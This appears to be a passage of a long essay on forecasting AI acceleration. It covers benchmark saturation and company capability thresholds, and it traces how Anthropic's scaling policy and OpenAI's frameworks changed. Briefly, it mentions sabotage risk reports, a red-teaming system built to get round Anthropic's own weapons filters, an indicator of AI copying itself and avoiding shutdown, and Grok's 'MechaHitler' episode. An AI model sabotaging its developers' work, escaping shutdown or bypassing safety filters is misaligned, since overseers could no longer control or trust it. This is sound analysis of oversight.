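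Converting the percentages to odds, meaning wins divided by losses, recovers the steady trend. In the table, the odds grow about 3.2-fold every year. But this works only while the machine wins some games and loses some. If it loses ten games out of ten, its rating could be 600 points below the champion's or 6,000 points below.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Benchmark scores often follow a similar S-shaped curve, and Epoch AI assumes this shape in its formula for the ECI. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, research-level mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct final answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the way through every problem scores zero.

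When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later it was 97.6%, the score OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for the model of that name. Astra then solved the one problem no AI had yet solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Over roughly the same period, the record ECI rose from 147.5 to 166, only slightly more than its trend predicted.

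Part of the rise on Tier 4 came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the test's 50 problems and removed seven. If the old version marked correct answers to all 19 of those problems as wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62%. The table lists the two versions separately.

| Model | Original problems | Corrected problems |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | – |
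| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | about 35% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% |

The row for GPT-5.5 comes from a company blog, Digital Applied (2026), so it deserves some caution. If it is right, GPT-5.5 gained about 37 points when the problems changed, which is two-fifths of the total rise from 5% to 97.6%. On the corrected problems alone, Astra scored about ten points higher than Fable 5, or four more problems out of 41.

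The early scores were not strictly comparable either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 the organisation let models use ten times as much text on each problem because models kept running out. Grok 4 scored 2% before that change, and technical errors affected eight of its 48 attempts.

OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems, which could inflate its models' scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives some reassurance about GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved five of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and ten of the 20 it could not. That result doesn't rule out inflated scores for later models.

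Even without these complications, a steady rise in general capability could have produced most of the leap. An S-shaped curve that gives 5% at an ECI of 147.5 and 97.6% at 166 gives about 92% at 162.5, which is Fable 5's ECI. Fable 5 scored 87.8%. The fit is rough, and the 5% comes from the faulty problems. But explaining how the test went from nearly impossible one summer to finished by the end of the next doesn't require assuming that progress sped up.

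The leap does not rule out an acceleration either, since faster progress would also have taken models from one end of the curve to the other. By September 2026 the test could no longer have shown an acceleration, because Astra had only one problem left to solve.

The ECI, which stayed near its trend, is better evidence on this point, but it combines many subjects, so a surge in one could barely show in the total. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 on a mathematics index and 164 on a software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Someone who followed only Tier 4 would therefore overestimate how much better Astra was in general, while the ECI alone would lead them to underestimate how much better it was at mathematics.

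### Several thresholds instead of one

A forecaster can keep the clarity of a threshold and avoid much of the illusion by setting several thresholds of increasing difficulty. Detecting acceleration takes at least three, because the dates on which AI passes them give two intervals to compare. If the chess machine faces opponents rated 200 points apart, drawing level with a new one every twelve months is steady progress, while intervals of twelve, eight and then five months show that it is speeding up. Because release dates are irregular, five or six thresholds would be safer than three.

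This requires knowing how far apart the thresholds are, which is easy for chess ratings and hard for mathematics. The next step up from Tier 4 might be the benchmark in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, built from 68 conjectures still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the four other models solved none.

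Astra was therefore at the top of Tier 4 and the bottom of the Erdős problems in the same season, so whether AI seemed to have finished with hard mathematics or barely started depended on the test. Nobody knows how much more capability the Erdős problems require, so the time AI takes to get through them can't yet be compared with the fourteen months it took on Tier 4. Successive versions of ARC-AGI have the same weakness.

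Designers can measure how much harder one test is than another if some models get middling scores on both. They can also order tasks by something they know beforehand, as METR does with the time people need. Either method is more informative than a single pass mark set far above current systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's "employee standard" on real tasks from Epoch's own work. That result alone doesn't show whether the models missed narrowly or by a long way, or whether they are catching up.

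The forecaster with the 28-point criterion has a similar gap. She counts a rise of less than 18 points as evidence against a takeoff, so a rise of 27 leaves her as undecided as a rise of 19, even though uncertainty in the scores could easily account for the missing point. She could divide the range into bands and write down how probable each one is with and without a takeoff. If she thinks a rise of 23 to 28 points is twice as likely with a takeoff as without one, a rise of 27 should double her odds of a takeoff.

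## How AI companies' own thresholds have held up

AI companies have published thresholds for their own models since 2023, when the models were still far below them. The history of those thresholds shows whether criteria written in advance can stay fixed, and whether the companies keep to them when doing so becomes expensive.

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. It grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic keeps the old versions of the policy on its website, with dated reasons for each change.

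### A doubling measured against 2018 to 2024

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no threshold for AI research. The version that took effect in October 2024 added one, which a model could meet either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

Anthropic defined the acceleration with a number. It would count as dramatic if the effective compute of the world's best model grew as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, expressed as the extra computing power that would have had the same result. Anthropic estimated its average yearly growth as

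4.2 (computing power) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35.

Two years of such growth multiply effective compute by 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

This criterion specifies a quantity, a threshold and a fixed past baseline, but the threshold is less certain than it looks because it depends on a factor of 3 that Anthropic called an informal estimate. If the true factor were 2, the threshold would be about 550, and if it were 4, about 2,200.

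Under the policy, Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer would decide, so the company was judging its own models.

### Five versions in 21 months

The table shows how Anthropic's definition of a dramatic acceleration changed.

| In effect from | What has to double | Compared with |
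|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Yearly progress in effective compute | The 2018–2024 average |
| March 2025 | The same | The same |
| February 2026 | AI progress that a model could produce in a year | 2018–2024 |
| April 2026 | Progress in overall AI capabilities, plausibly because of automated research | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | The same | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI |

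In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into two, one for automating an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration. In the 2024 version, Anthropic had expected either to require protection against theft by governments. The new version required that protection only for a dramatic acceleration. For automating an entry-level researcher, it required the lower ASL-3 security standard and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

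Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped the entry-level researcher as a threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet that threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Dropping a criterion just as it becomes hard to deny that AI has met it looks like drift. In Anthropic's defence, it had already begun publishing reports on whether its models might sabotage its work, so that safety would not rest on those subjective judgements alone. The rewritten policy also recommends that companies make a strong argument against sabotage for any AI system they rely on heavily. Much of the safeguard survived, but the public lost a dated yes or no on whether AI could do a junior researcher's job, which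 would be useful to anyone watching for a takeoff.

Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in April after readers noticed an ambiguity. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. The revised policy specified that it meant the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

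Anthropic described the change as mostly a clarification, but it also replaced the baseline. Nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving today without AI's help, though anyone can calculate the average for 2018 to 2024 from published data.

The new baseline soon caused problems. Suppose progress averaged 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and its fastest sustained rate was 10. Suppose also that it would have slowed to 5 by now without AI's help, but is 12 with it.

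| Version | Points a year needed | Would 12 be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 16 | No |
| April 2026 | 10 | Yes |
| July 2026 | 20 | No |

Under the April wording, AI could meet the threshold mainly by making up for a slowdown in human research. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ruled this out by requiring progress to be twice as fast as both baselines. Anthropic explained that if AI only offsets a slowdown, the overall rate of progress may stay constant, which gives no strong reason to expect further acceleration.

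That is a good reason, and it keeps a rate distinct from an acceleration. But a criterion with two baselines is at least as hard to meet as one with either baseline alone, so Anthropic made the threshold stricter four months before declaring that it had met the threshold. It also replaced the statement that the trend "could" lead to further acceleration with one that further acceleration "seems likely". Anthropic admits in the policy's list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

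The July wording also doesn't say when AI's contributions became significant. The date matters because the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. If AI's help was still minor in 2025, the fastest unaided rate is 15.5 and progress has to reach 31 points a year. If AI's help already mattered in 2024, progress has to reach only about 17, just above the recent rate. The first reading is more plausible, because people did most of the research in 2024.

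Anthropic has written clearer criteria for smaller goals. In February 2026 it set out to build an automated system that could get round its own filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to try. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it was moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the goal on 6 October, and keeps the original wording beside the result. Anthropic again assessed its own work, but it compared the system with people whose results it could count, which is much easier than comparing AI progress with a world in which AI does not help.

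### The pledge to pause

The first policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic would still pause training of any new model that matched or exceeded one requiring ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

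The February 2026 rewrite kept a threshold for AI research but made the pause depend on competitors. Anthropic would delay its work if it had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have a model past the threshold, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if every competitor at or near that level had strong safety measures that Anthropic did not yet match.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: governments had acted slowly, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself, and "pre-set capability levels" had turned out to be far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were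 ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

This last reason is a serious problem for anyone who writes criteria in advance. A threshold can fail even when everyone acts in good faith, because the models improve faster than researchers can test them.

Anthropic had also made the argument about competitors long before the rewrite, so it did not invent the objection in 2026 to get out of a pause. A footnote to the 2024 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

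But the footnote is also an argument against the rewrite. Anthropic already had an exception for the case it feared, where careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, and it acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception when needed. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

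Whether Anthropic should have kept the pledge does not affect whether its threshold is good evidence. Dropping the pledge removed a consequence of crossing the threshold, but did not change what counts as an acceleration. The company may even judge more honestly now, since having to stop work after crossing the threshold would give it a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it.

### From "not met" to "met" in two months

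In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not met the criterion of a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The same month, it reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" had risen steeply to 26%.

The two statements are compatible because the 26% is a level and the criterion concerns a rate. If all the research tasks took equal time and staff did them one after another, AI could finish the 26% it leads instantly and the whole programme would still take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35. To double the speed this way, AI would have to finish half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, since people still supervise the ones it leads. Naam responded to claims like Anthropic's by saying that the level had risen but the rate had not kept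 climbing. That was a fair reading of the public evidence in September, before METR published what it found inside the company.

By early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and it told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company added that it had not always promptly recognised significant acceleration in its models' development and might fail to again.

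This admission supports the worry that people who work with AI every day can miss an acceleration, but it doesn't show why Anthropic's staff missed one. They may have got used to rapid progress, or they may have had to wait for enough new models to measure the trend. Companies also have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

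Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's wording supports him. Anthropic allowed for a "projected" acceleration as early as October 2024, and the July 2026 version applies if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling. Anthropic therefore did not loosen the criterion in November to include forecasts.

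A forecast is still weaker evidence than a measurement, and the two may have different consequences. In the April version, Anthropic required outside experts to review any heavily redacted risk report that covered a model past the threshold. It is unclear whether that review is required if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has.

The declaration is still the best sign that Anthropic did not rewrite the threshold to avoid meeting it. The company had made the test stricter in July and could have waited for more data, since METR's estimate of the speed-up, 1.9, was slightly below 2 and had a wide margin of error. Outsiders cannot tell how closely Anthropic followed its own wording, because it has not published the calculation behind its expectation.

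Anthropic did slow down that month. In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described voluntary steps the company was taking. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the essay. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

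A six-week delay is more than symbolic, but Anthropic chose its length and conditions when it already knew the result. Under the original pledge, the pause would have lasted until the safeguards were adequate.

### Which revisions look like drift

The changes to Anthropic's policy differ in when the company gave its reasons and in whether they altered the criterion itself or only the consequences of meeting it.

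| Change | Date | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for careless competitors | October 2024 | Reason stated before the result |
| Entry-level researcher dropped | February 2026 | Criterion rewritten as the models came near it |
| Baseline changed, then a second one added | April and July 2026 | Criterion rewritten as the models came near it |
| Pause made conditional on competitors | February 2026 | Consequence removed while a threshold stayed |

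The rewritten criteria deserve the most suspicion from anyone judging whether AI is accelerating. Dropping the entry-level researcher criterion did more damage than changing the baselines, because Anthropic did not replace it with an equally simple one. The April and July changes addressed specific problems and left a test that the company could still meet.

Anthropic has also relaxed rules after breaking them. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. This is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but it announced the missed deadline and the easier rule together.

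In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. The earlier version had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a government. Anthropic explained that few employees would be able to steal a model and that the dangers did not depend much on theft. That may be right, but it was equally true when Anthropic wrote the stricter rule.

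A single revision can make a threshold easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons originally concerned AI that could significantly help a team create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026 it has covered weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, which makes it easier to meet. But AI now has to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which makes it harder. Judging whether Anthropic relaxed the threshold overall would require a particular model to test against both wordings.

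### OpenAI's thresholds and its research intern

OpenAI used a much higher bar than Anthropic for a dangerous acceleration. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* had two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model would reach "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It would reach "Critical" if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gave the example of an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

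The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. A reader who knows only whether a company has crossed its own threshold therefore learns little about how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's baseline has the advantage of being a specific year, so it does not move with progress.

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the intern would use an enormous amount of computing power and warned that OpenAI might fail completely, but the announcement did not include a test for whether OpenAI had built the intern.

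On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It now defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

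OpenAI met its deadline, but nobody can determine whether it met the original standard, because Altman's announcement was not precise enough. The later definition is a reasonable reading of "intern", since human interns also need direction and help. A critic could equally say that a system that needs help with most half-day tasks isn't automated. If Altman had stated in 2025 how often people could step in, the intervention figure would have settled the argument.

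Under OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's board could decide when the company had achieved AGI, even though the decision would affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, this arrangement takes the verdict away from the party that benefits from it. But the companies did not say in their announcement who would sit on the panel or what test it would use. Unless the contract contains an unpublished definition, the experts would have to choose their criterion for AGI after seeing the system they were to judge.

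## How forecasts, bets and fixed questions have held up

Forecasters outside the AI companies have also recorded predictions, usually with numbers and dates, and many of those dates have passed. These forecasters have less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI from an unwelcome result, but many of them judge the accuracy of their own predictions.

### AI 2027, marked by its own team

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeoff during 2027 and makes predictions for each stage leading up to it. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that they thought specific details were worth including even if any one of them was unlikely to come true. Lifland himself expected a superhuman AI programmer around 2030, so he would not have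 been surprised if events moved more slowly than the scenario.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and concluded that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though this varied a great deal between quantities.

| Quantity | Predicted | Actual |
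|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench score started at 72% and rose by only about a fifth as much as predicted. But OpenAI later found faulty tests in about one in six problems. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%, just below the predicted score.

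The time horizon forecast has two grades because the team had published a graph with an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the line on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace of a line from the model behind the scenario. Readers will think AI fell well behind if they remember the graph, or that it was on schedule if they trust the model.

The overall figure also depends on how the team averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. Counting all 15 equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The team averaged within categories first, which gave a lower figure. They had a sensible reason for this, since they think computing power is a weaker indicator of how capable AI has become than other measures.

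The most important prediction for a takeoff, uplift, was the hardest to grade. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research, and a writer at Second Thoughts pointed out that it had scored only 17%. Lifland replied that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the team's figure was "more of an educated guess", and that the team had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story. Suppose the team had expected uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year, and it really rose from 1.1 to 1.3. It grew as much as predicted, but measured from the original starting point it did not grow at all. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the grade is harsh. The grade is a poor guide to the rate of progress, but in this example AI would still help researchers less than the story predicted.

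In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70–90%, or "about 75%" in Kokotajlo's words. The team had also removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and graded public and internal uplift separately, so the new figure doesn't show that AI had sped up since February. The team's biggest error was in predicting how many people would name AI as an important issue. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, but they kept the prediction in the results, so the doubt did not improve their grade.

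*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside reader's comparison of the AI-2027 scenario with events six months after its release, found reality roughly one month behind, or at about 83% of the predicted pace. People who grade themselves may be too generous, but this reader's assessment was more favorable than the team's own. The reader treated two versions of a benchmark as interchangeable, which the team might not have done.

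The team had more freedom in grading the predictions without numbers, and judged most of them to be on pace. For example, the story said that AI systems in normal use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and users had partly prompted this, so the team left open whether the prediction had failed. They also admitted that one passage they got right had already been true when they wrote it.

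Graders can limit their own discretion by saying what would change each verdict. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider graded the main predictions of a 2024 essay whose author expected AGI by 2027, and listed in advance the evidence that would reverse each grade.

The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, and it counts one as a miss if it comes true after its twelve months are up, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Under that rule, a prediction that a company will reach $500 billion fails if the company gets there four months late. The pace figure records the four-month delay, which makes it more useful for measuring how fast AI is moving.

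### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She scored the predictions as of 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

AI had clearly done two of the likely tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple visual novel, and it was close to making a coherent four-minute film. Cotra couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. AI hadn't clearly done any of the harder tasks, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

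Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but a simple count of the milestones reached doesn't show this. If AI was equally likely to reach each milestone in any remaining month, it should have reached about three of the five likely ones and perhaps one of the five harder ones by mid-August, which is close to what happened. She based her estimate mostly on her sense of how far ahead AI was in each area, especially mathematics.

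Cotra's most awkward verdict was also about mathematics. She had given a 20% chance that AI could write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal would publish. AI systems then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. She called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics itself. She may be right about what she meant, but forecasters are supposed to write down criteria so that readers don't have to rely on the forecaster's memory.

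She also had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of the scoring. Fable scored the birthday party as probably having happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol scored it as probably not having happened.

Cotra reported on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. She predicted that the leading companies' annualised revenue would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from too low a starting figure. A friend who looked into it put the figure at about $6.4 billion, which would mean that revenue grew less than fivefold rather than nearly sevenfold.

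### Panels of experts

Larger groups also overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated revenue for 2025. Forecasters in a survey expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Their revenue forecast was about half of what the companies earned.

In 2026, by contrast, forecasts of AI capability were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts on AI. The median expert expected AI to score 14% on one coding benchmark, and a model then scored 33%. The panel also expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR had already recorded 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May. If the 80% horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for the 50% horizon, it would have reached 3.4 hours less than three weeks later. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

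The benchmark error is smaller than it looks, because scores rise fastest in the middle of the S-shaped curve. If this benchmark's curve is about as steep as FrontierMath Tier 4's seemed to be, going from 14% to 33% takes about three ECI points, so the experts were off by less than three months at the recent rate. The time-horizon error is larger, since the panel's year-end figure was nearly out of date almost eight months before the year ended.

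A missed benchmark forecast is not necessarily strong evidence about a takeoff. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overestimating scores in 2025 should not lead forecasters as a group to change their timelines much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines because she doubts that benchmarks measure what matters. She could reasonably keep her low forecast for a takeoff after a high score, as long as she had that doubt before the score came in.

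### Indicators that both sides chose

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested whether people who disagree about AI can choose observations that would bring their views closer together. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes a project that ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, some worried about AI risk and some sceptical of it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group's median was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

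The participants discussed the subject at length and looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point, or 5%.

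An invented example shows how two groups can agree on an indicator and still disagree after seeing it.

| | Chance the indicator appears | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 40% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |

The worried person starts at 20% and the sceptic at 0.1%, a gap of about 20 points. If the indicator appears, the sceptic's estimate rises tenfold to 1%, but the worried person's rises by six points, so the gap widens to 25 points. If it doesn't appear, the gap narrows, but only to about 16 points. Both people have followed Bayes' rule. They still disagree because most of their difference is about what happens after 2030, and the indicator provides little evidence about that.

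The discussion itself did little to change people's beliefs. Matthews, a journalist who covered the project, noted that so much exposure to new information and opposing arguments would have changed them more if a lack of information were causing the disagreement. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

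Even a carefully chosen indicator can be unclear. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report couldn't tell whether its question about self-copying AI required the AI only to restart copies of itself after someone deactivated one, or also to break into secured computing clusters. The reader estimated that the second would take a team of engineers. If the two sides read the question differently, they could disagree about whether the same finding meets it.

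The project studied risk over a century, so its 5% doesn't apply directly to arguments about acceleration. People who disagree about whether AI will speed up by 2028 are arguing about fewer unobserved years, and an early indicator should bring them closer to agreement.

### Metaculus and the Atari game

A person can avoid drift completely by never changing the question. Since January 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus has had a question open called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It still has its early wording, which requires a single system to pass four tests.

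| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass one of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd schemas (sentences with ambiguous pronouns) | Score at least 90% on a robust version |
| SAT mathematics | Score as well as the 75th percentile of students, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Learn it from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play |

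The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it sees in the game, so developers can't qualify by combining four specialised programs. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority vote.

Metaculus later changed the title of the still-open question from "Artificial General Intelligence" to the more modest "weakly general AI". This is a small case of the relabelling that Schank described. Forecasters who look only at the four tests can ignore the change.

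Two of the four requirements have become hard to test. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, but *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Loebner version is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to expose the machine. A model that could easily get the required SAT marks may be disqualified by its training data, because language models learn from much of the public internet, which contains many old exams. Outsiders can't check, because companies rarely publish that data.

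*Montezuma's Revenge* was a famous challenge for game-playing AI in the 2010s, and companies have little commercial reason to return to it. One trader on the play-money prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against simply "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". The question may therefore stay open until someone runs the tests, even if a system that could pass them already exists.

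The forecasts are hard to interpret. At the end of August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. It then moved steadily later.

| Date of forecast | Median | Time left until the median |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | about 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 24 months |
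| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | about 25 months |

Over those eleven months, forecasters pushed the date back by sixteen months. Someone watching only this question would think AI had slowed down, although the record ECI score rose from 150 to 162.5.

Much of the delay follows from the passage of time. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026 and another 25% to dates after 5 June 2030. Someone who held those beliefs and had learnt only that no system had qualified by late July 2026 would rule out the dates that had passed and spread their probability over the rest. Interpolating between the published points puts that person's new median at about the middle of 2029. The actual median was most of a year earlier, so the forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic about AI.

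That calculation is rough. The group of forecasters changed, some rarely update their forecasts, and the question could still resolve to a past date because its rules date a success from the first public description of the system. But the calculation is good enough to show that a later median is weak evidence of slower progress. We can learn from the question that nobody has demonstrated a qualifying system, and that forecasters thought there was a fair chance somebody would have by now.

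### Public bets

A bet makes being wrong costly and gives both sides a reason to insist on clear terms. In January 2023, ChatGPT earned a D on a midterm exam set by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of six such exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm in March 2023.

In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf". He wrote this even though one exam was not enough to lose the bet and he could have waited six years before conceding anything. He had set and marked the exam himself, so he couldn't easily blame the test. This is one of the clearest cases of a written criterion changing a sceptic's mind, though someone who makes public bets is probably more willing than most to admit a mistake.

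Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a broader bet at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing long programs without bugs, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Neither man has lost yet, so we don't know how the loser will respond. A computer can check the proofs, but arguments are most likely over the tasks that need human judges, such as the scientific discovery.

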